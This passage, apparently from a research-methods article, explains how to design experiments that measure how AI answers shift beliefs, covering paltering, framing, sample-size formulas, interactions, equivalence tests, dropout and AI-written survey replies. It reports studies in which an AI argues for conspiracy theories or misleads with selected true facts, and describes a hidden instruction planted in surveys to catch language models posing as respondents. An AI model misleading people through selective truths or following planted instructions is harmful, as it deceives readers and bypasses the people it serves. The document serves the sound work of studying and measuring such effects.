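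Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate two questions. One is whether people are easier to persuade of true conclusions than of false ones. The other is whether false statements support a given conclusion better than true ones.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *True or false conclusions* | | |
| Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, Studies 1 and 2 | Arguing against a conspiracy theory or for it | No clear difference |
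| Danry and colleagues | Right or wrong verdicts, with explanations | Wrong ones changed ratings more |
| Jones and colleagues | Arguing for the right or the wrong answer | Truth did better only with very confident people |
| *True or false statements* | | |
| Allen and colleagues | Selected facts or falsehoods | Falsehoods had no larger effect |
| Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, Studies 2 and 3 | Promoting a theory with only accurate arguments, or with inventions allowed | Accurate arguments persuaded less |

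*Truth Wins* is hard to place in the table because a writer who sets out to say something false may change both the conclusion and the evidence for it.

Only the comparisons between true and false statements bear on paltering, and their two results differ, likely because some subjects offer more useful facts than others. Mainstream reporting often contains enough true statements to make a subject look good or bad, so a writer gains little by inventing false ones. A person defending a far-fetched conspiracy theory soon runs out of facts, so lying helps. If this is right, an AI answer can mislead without falsehoods when the subject has enough suitable facts, as the supplement reply did with only one.

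A message's total influence depends on how many people see it as well as on how much it changes each reader's mind. According to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*, Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand found that factual Facebook posts that cast doubt on COVID-19 vaccines did far more damage overall than posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false. If a false post has twice the effect of a factual one on each reader, but 20 times as many people see the factual one, the factual post does 10 times as much damage. An experiment that shows every participant one text measures only the effect per reader.

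### Changing one thing at a time

Accurate text can clearly change what people believe, but these experiments mostly changed several features at once. *JANUS* (2026), a benchmark for truthful but misleading AI text, draws on earlier research into several ways to mislead people with true statements, such as selecting and emphasizing certain facts, describing the same fact in a different but equivalent way, reordering arguments, and giving more or less precise numbers. An experimenter could use versions of the supplement reply to test three kinds of change separately.

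| What changes | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | "No interactions were reported, and nobody had a serious side effect." | "No interactions were reported, and one participant in ten dropped out." |
| Framing | "95 percent of participants had no side effects." | "5 percent of participants had side effects." |
| Implicature | "No interactions were reported in the manufacturer's trial", from an assistant that has read the full report | The same words, from an assistant that has seen only a one-line summary |

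Changing the selection almost always changes the implicature too, because readers draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. Changing the framing can also do this, because a speaker who mentions the 5 percent may seem to be giving a warning. The comparison in the last row keeps the words the same, which avoids this problem, as in the experiments on what a speaker knows.

The same approach would work for Allen and colleagues' articles. Experimenters could give everyone the negative article built from selected facts, and tell half of the readers that the writer had deliberately left out everything favorable. Both groups would see the same facts, but the informed readers would have no reason to treat the lack of favorable facts as a sign that there were none. Suppose the target claim is "The company did nothing admirable last year", which is false. If the article raised credence in it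 by 12 points among readers who weren't told about the omission and by 7 among those who were, about 5 points would come from trusting the writer to be fair. The experimenters would also need to check that both groups believed the reported facts equally.

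## How many participants and how many answers

An experiment with too few participants will often miss a real belief shift and will probably overestimate the size of any it does find. Researchers therefore calculate how many people they need before recruiting. If they want to draw conclusions about an AI system and not just about one of its answers, they also need to decide how many answers to test.

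### The basic rule

Suppose *n* people read the supplement reply and another *n* people don't. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the credences within each group. The difference between the groups' averages then has this standard error:

*standard error = σ × √(2/n)*

By the usual 5 percent standard, a difference is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true shift, *δ*, were exactly that large, random error would push half of all estimates below the line. For 80 percent of experiments to find a significant result, the true shift has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Statisticians call this percentage the experiment's *power*. Setting *δ* equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

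*n per group = 2 × 2.8² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²*

To detect a shift of 5 points when credences have a standard deviation of 25 points, the researchers need 15.7 × (25/5)², or about 392 people per group. With a standard deviation of 30, they would need about 565.

### What a baseline saves

A baseline reduces this number because it explains some of the differences between people. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the first and second estimates within a group. If both estimates have variance *σ*², the change between them has variance 2(1 − *ρ*)*σ*². A regression on the baseline leaves a variance of (1 − *ρ*²)*σ*² unexplained. The required sample is proportional to the variance, so researchers can multiply 392 by 2(1 − *ρ*) for a comparison of change scores, or by 1 − *ρ*² for the regression.

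| Correlation | Later credences only | Change scores | Regression on the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 392 | 785 | 392 |
| 0.5 | 392 | 392 | 294 |
| 0.7 | 392 | 235 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 392 | 78 | 75 |

*A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance* (Borm, Fransen and Lemmens, 2007) checked the regression's multiplier with simulated trials. The multiplier was accurate for groups of 25 or more, and adding one person to each group made it accurate for smaller groups.

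When the correlation between the before and after answers is below 0.5, change scores need more participants than ignoring the baseline would, because subtracting a poor predictor adds more random variation than it removes. The regression never has this problem, but it can still lose its advantage if asking for a probability beforehand weakens the shift. At a correlation of 0.7, if the baseline question reduced the shift by more than 29 percent, the shift would be harder to detect than if the question had not been asked.

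### Correlations in real studies

Assuming a correlation of 0.7 may be too optimistic when the two questions are asked far apart in time. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, found an average correlation of 0.50 between patients' first and later questionnaire scores, based on 464 correlations from 20 medical trials. But those patients answered again between a week and two years later, while participants in belief experiments usually answer twice in one session.

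The figures published with *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* suggest a higher correlation between first and later ratings. In this experiment, 554 people rated their confidence in a COVID-19 conspiracy theory before and after the intervention. Some talked to a chatbot labeled as an AI, some to one presented as a human expert, and the rest were in a control group. Across the AI-label and control groups, the first rating and the group people were in together explained 61 percent of the variation in later ratings. The group accounted for only about 4 percent, which implies a correlation of about 0.77 within groups. With the human-label group included, the correlation was about 0.71.

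Individual changes varied much more in some groups than the averages show. Judging by the standard errors, their standard deviation was about 6 points in the control group, 17 in the AI-label group and 22 in the human-label group. The chatbot changed some people's ratings a lot and others' hardly at all, while almost everyone in the control group repeated their first rating. When spreads differ this much, putting more people in the group that varies more makes the comparison more precise. For a comparison of changes in the AI-label and control groups, dividing 400 people evenly would give a standard error of 1.27 points. Putting 300 in the AI-label group and 100 in the control group would reduce it to 1.15, the same improvement as recruiting 23 percent more people and dividing them evenly.

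Researchers should take the correlation and the standard deviation from the same study, because selecting people by their baselines changes both. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is an updated account of the experiments in which an AI argued for or against a conspiracy theory. The experiments kept only people with baselines between 25 and 75, and in the first study those baselines had a standard deviation of about 11 points.

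Suppose researchers applied the same selection to a population with a standard deviation of 25 and a correlation of 0.7. The correlation would fall to about 0.41, and the standard deviation of later credences would fall to about 20. The regression would leave as much variation unexplained as before, so researchers would still need about 200 people per group. If they combined the new correlation with the old standard deviation, they would recruit 327 per group.

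Small pilot studies don't estimate either number reliably. Walters and colleagues describe a trial of shoulder exercises whose researchers first planned for 91 patients per group, assuming a standard deviation of 24 points. They then ran a pilot with 24 patients, estimated a standard deviation of 16.8 points and a correlation of 0.5, and cut the plan to 34 per group. But with only 24 patients in the pilot, the true standard deviation could easily have been above 23 points, which would have required about 65 patients per group.

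A safer approach is to recalculate the sample size partway through the experiment, using the spread of everyone's answers without looking at who read which text. The researchers don't see the effect, so they can't choose to stop when it looks favorable. *Blinded sample size recalculation in randomized controlled trials with analysis of covariance* (Kanata, Hagiwara and Oba, 2025) studies this method for experiments that use the regression.

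### The sample for the implied part

The implied part of a shift is the difference between the actual and blocked versions. Researchers need only those two groups to measure it, so the basic rule applies. When the literal and implied parts change beliefs in the same direction, each is smaller than the total shift. An effect half as large needs four times the sample, because the formula squares the shift.

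| Shift to detect (points) | People per group, no baseline | People per group, with a baseline (correlation 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98 | 50 |
| 5 | 392 | 200 |
| 2.5 | 1,570 | 800 |

An experiment designed to detect a total shift of 10 points would therefore need four times as many people per group to detect an implied part of 5 points.

Correcting for the doubts that the disclaimer itself creates does require a difference between differences. In the earlier example, the gap between the actual and blocked replies was 15 points, and the corrected estimate was 11. Without baselines, researchers would need about 87 people in total to detect the 15-point gap and about 650 to detect the 11-point one. The corrected estimate needs more people because the effect is smaller, four averages contribute random error instead of two, and there are twice as many groups to fill.

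### When an interaction needs 16 times the sample

Researchers often want to know whether an answer misleads some people more than others. Statisticians call such a difference in effect an *interaction*. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), Andrew Gelman explains why interactions are hard to detect.

Suppose a reply shifts the average credence by 10 points, 12.5 among people who often use AI and 7.5 among people who don't. The difference between those two shifts, called the interaction, is 5 points, half the average effect. If each group makes up half the sample, the interaction's standard error is twice that of the average effect, because it is calculated from four averages, each from a quarter of the participants, instead of two averages, each from half. The interaction is therefore a quarter as large as the average effect, relative to its standard error.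 To detect it as reliably, researchers must make its standard error a quarter as large, which takes 16 times as many participants.

The factor depends on how much the effects differ, as Gelman's 2023 post on the same rule illustrates with other figures.

| Shift among frequent users | Shift among others | Interaction | Total sample compared with the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 16 times |
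| 15 | 5 | 10 | 4 times |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | The same |

An experiment with 80 percent power to detect the average effect has only 10 percent power to detect an interaction half that size. Statistically significant estimates of that interaction will overstate its true size more than threefold on average.

The same difficulty arises when researchers test whether a change to the experiment weakens an effect. For example, they might test whether the supplement reply misleads people less when those people know that the assistant saw only a one-line summary. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, calculates that if the change removes 70 percent of the effect, the new experiment needs four times as many people per group as the original. It also has twice as many groups, so an original with 100 participants needs a follow-up with 800. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction* sorts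 these changes in an effect, called interactions, into 12 types and recommends sample sizes. The types depend on how large the effect is and whether it reverses, vanishes or only weakens.

Interactions are easier to find when effects and samples are large. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues pooled the conversations from all four of their studies in which the AI argued as instructed. They used a machine-learning method to estimate how much different people's belief in a theory would differ depending on whether the AI argued for or against it. The gap ranged from 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter of participants to 39.1 in the most persuadable. People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, while frequent users of AI moved less.

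### Why more readers can't replace more answers

If 10,000 people read the supplement reply, researchers can measure its effect very precisely. But they still know little about how often the assistant misleads people, because its next answer may be much better or worse. Judd, Westfall and Kenny raise the same issue about therapy in their 2017 review. A researcher comparing two treatments for depression wants the result to apply to other therapists as well as other patients, but adding patients doesn't show how other therapists would do.

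Let *τ* be the standard deviation of the true belief shifts across the answers a model might give, *k* the number of answers tested, and *n* the number of readers per group, divided evenly among the answers. The standard error of the model's average effect is approximately

*√(τ²/k + 2σ²(1 − ρ²)/n)*

The first part comes from testing only some of the model's answers, and the second comes from testing only some of its possible readers, so adding readers shrinks only the second. The table uses a *τ* of 8 points, with the same standard deviation of 25 and correlation of 0.7 as before.

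| Readers per group | 1 answer | 10 answers | 40 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.20 | 3.10 | 2.19 | 1.96 |
| 1,000 | 8.04 | 2.65 | 1.50 | 1.13 |
| 10,000 | 8.00 | 2.54 | 1.29 | 0.84 |

Using 40 answers and 200 readers per group gives a more precise estimate than using 10 answers and 10,000 readers per group, even though each of the 40 answers has only five readers.

The psychologist Herbert Clark warned in 1973 that researchers who tested a few words were treating them as if they were the whole language. The equivalent mistake here is to test 10 answers with 1,000 readers per group and calculate the standard error from the readers alone, which gives 0.80 points instead of 2.65. If the model's answers had no effect on average, with some raising belief and others lowering it, about 56 percent of such experiments would still produce a statistically significant result.

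The remedy is a regression that treats both the participants and the texts as random samples. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* explains how to fit one with ordinary statistical software. This keeps the analysis from understating the uncertainty, but it can't make up for a shortage of texts. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014) show in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* that with a fixed set of texts, power can level off well below 100 percent however many people take part. Their later paper, *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, recommends that replications use new texts, and often more of them, because reusing the old ones would also reproduce their peculiarities.

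To estimate *τ*, researchers have to separate real differences between answers from random error. Suppose they test 40 answers, with 25 readers per group for each answer, and the 40 estimated shifts have a standard deviation of 9.5 points. Each estimate has a standard error of about 5, so *τ* is about √(9.5² − 5²), or 8 points. Real differences between topics can be large. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' experiments, arguing for and against a theory left people 38.7 points apart when the theory was that 9/11 was an inside job, and 18.3 points apart when it was about a cover-up at Area 51. These are the most extreme of 18 topics, so random error probably exaggerates the gap between them.

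The answers should also be a random sample of what the model tells its users. If the experimenters pick 40 answers because they look misleading, the results will apply only to misleading-looking answers. Forty replies to one question are less useful than replies to 40 questions, because replies to the same question may all leave out the same fact. To measure how much the model's answers imply, the researchers need a blocked version of every answer. *τ* is then the spread of the implied parts, which could be larger or smaller than the spread of the total shifts.

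### Showing that a shift is negligible

A developer who wants to show that an answer does not mislead people much needs an *equivalence test*, because a nonsignificant result can't establish this. Before collecting data, the researchers choose the largest shift they would consider negligible, say 3 points. They then test whether the true shift is above −3 and whether it is below 3, and conclude that it is negligible only if both tests are significant. At the 5 percent level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between −3 and 3.

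If the true shift is zero, 80 percent power requires about

*n per group = 17.1 × (1 − ρ²) × (σ/margin)²*

With a margin of 3 points and the usual assumptions, the study needs about 607 people per group. If the developer only wants to know whether the answer raises belief in a false claim, one test is enough, and it needs about 438 people per group.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues make their null results more informative by reporting how large a difference the data rule out. In their first study, arguing for a theory moved people 1.5 points further than arguing against it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.95 to 4.01, which rules out a difference of much more than 4 points in either direction. But 4 points is almost a third of the 13.6-point effect of arguing for a theory, so the two kinds of argument may not be equally persuasive.

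Even then, the answer may badly mislead a few readers, because if 6 percent of all readers raise their probability by 50 points and the rest don't change theirs, the average rises by only 3 points.

### Several target claims at once

An answer may suggest more than one false claim, and testing each claim separately raises the chance of a false positive. With five unrelated claims, each tested at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one significant result is 23 percent even if the answer has no effect. The simplest correction is to test each claim at the 1 percent level. To keep 80 percent power for each, the researchers would need 298 people per group instead of 200. They can avoid needing the extra people by naming one main claim in advance, or by averaging the credences in related claims and testing only the average.

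In their study of unfolding conspiracy theories, Costello, Rabb and colleagues corrected for comparing three groups, but not for measuring four outcomes. Most of their main results would survive a stricter correction. One of the weaker results was that belief in "hidden or undisclosed factors" behind the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump fell 4.5 points more after the debunking conversation than after the list of facts (p = 0.018). Multiplying that p-value by four, the simplest correction for four outcomes, gives 0.072, which is no longer significant. This correction is stricter than necessary when outcomes are closely related, as these were, so the result is uncertain.

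### Unequal dropout

If 10 percent of participants will leave early, researchers who need 200 people per group should recruit about 222 per group. The extra recruits make up for the lost precision but do not correct any bias that arises when different kinds of people leave different groups.

Researchers can calculate how large that bias could be with *Lee bounds*, a method the economist David Lee published in 2009. Suppose 98 percent of the control group finishes but only 90 percent of the readers do. To make the rates equal, the researchers remove about 8 percent of the remaining control participants. They do the calculation twice, once without the participants who gave the highest credences and once without those who gave the lowest. If credences have a standard deviation of 25 points, this moves the control average by about 4 points in either direction. If the measured shift is 5 points,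 the true shift could then be anywhere from about 1 to 9. Recruiting 10,000 participants instead of 400 would barely narrow that range.

This is why Costello, Rabb and colleagues' first experiment, the Trump one, was more vulnerable than their second, the Kirk one. In the Trump experiment, about 8 percent of the people assigned to the debunking conversation quit. In the Kirk experiment, 28 people quit the debunking conversation, 12 quit the chat about pets and 3 quit the list of facts, which was less than 3 percent of each group. The people who quit the Trump experiment trusted AI slightly more than those who stayed, so skeptics weren't the only ones who left.

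Giving the groups similar tasks is the best protection against uneven dropout. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' studies, everyone discussed their own theory, and dropout did not differ between those who heard arguments for it and those who heard arguments against it. The actual and blocked versions of the supplement reply differ by one sentence, so similar numbers of people should drop out of each group.

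Many more participants drop out before a follow-up survey. Of the people who believed a conspiracy theory about the events, 58 percent returned two months after the Trump experiment and 84 percent returned about a month after the Kirk experiment. To have 200 people per group at the follow-up, researchers would have to start with about 342 per group at the first rate or 239 at the second. In the Kirk follow-up, people who had talked to the debunking AI believed other popular conspiracy theories 3.3 points less than the control groups did. When the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of people who tended not to return, the difference fell to 2.3 points and could have been due to chance.

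### Replies written by AI

Some people who take online surveys for money may have an AI answer for them. Costello, Rabb and colleagues checked for this by hiding an instruction that a person would not notice but a language model might follow. This caught 3 of the 976 respondents who began the Trump experiment in July 2024, and 10 of the 2,249 who began the Kirk experiment in September 2025. Both rates are below half a percent, but the true rates could be higher because an AI that ignored the instruction would have gone undetected.

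If 10 percent of replies come from AI systems that give the same probability whatever they read, a true shift of 5 points will look like 4.5, and researchers will need about 247 people per group instead of 200. AI systems that react to the answer can distort the result much more. If they raise their probability by 30 points after reading it, the measured shift would be 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 7.5 points, and recruiting more people would not correct the error. The implied part is especially vulnerable, because a language model may be much better or worse than a hurried human at noticing what an answer leaves out.

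Researchers should screen for AI-written replies before assigning people to groups, so that the texts can't influence who gets excluded. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues checked for bots and inattentive people in several ways before the conversation. They also disabled pasting in the chat window. This stops people from pasting a chatbot's reply, but it doesn't stop an AI agent that can type.

### Simulating the experiment

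The formulas above assume that everyone's credence shifts by the same amount and that nobody reaches the end of the scale. Real data rarely behave so well. Researchers can find out what their own design would detect by simulating it, a method that MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions* demonstrates with a short program. For the supplement experiment, they would:

1. Invent a few hundred participants whose baselines resemble those in a pilot study, including the people who answer 0, 50 or 100.
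2. Assign each one to a group and an answer, and generate a second credence that includes that answer's shift and some random variation.
3. Round the credences as real people do, keep them between 0 and 100, and remove some participants to represent dropout.
4. Run the planned analysis and record whether the result is significant.
5. Repeat all this thousands of times with new random numbers.

The share of repetitions that give a significant result estimates the power. With only 100 repetitions, an estimate of 80 percent could easily be wrong by 8 percentage points, but with 10,000 it should be right to within one point. Researchers can then vary the number of readers or answers to see which raises power most for the same money.

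Researchers should also run the simulation with no true effect on average. About 5 percent of the results should then be significant. If the simulation includes real differences between 10 answers but the planned analysis ignores them, as in the example above, close to 56 percent will be significant, and the researchers can fix the analysis before paying any participants.
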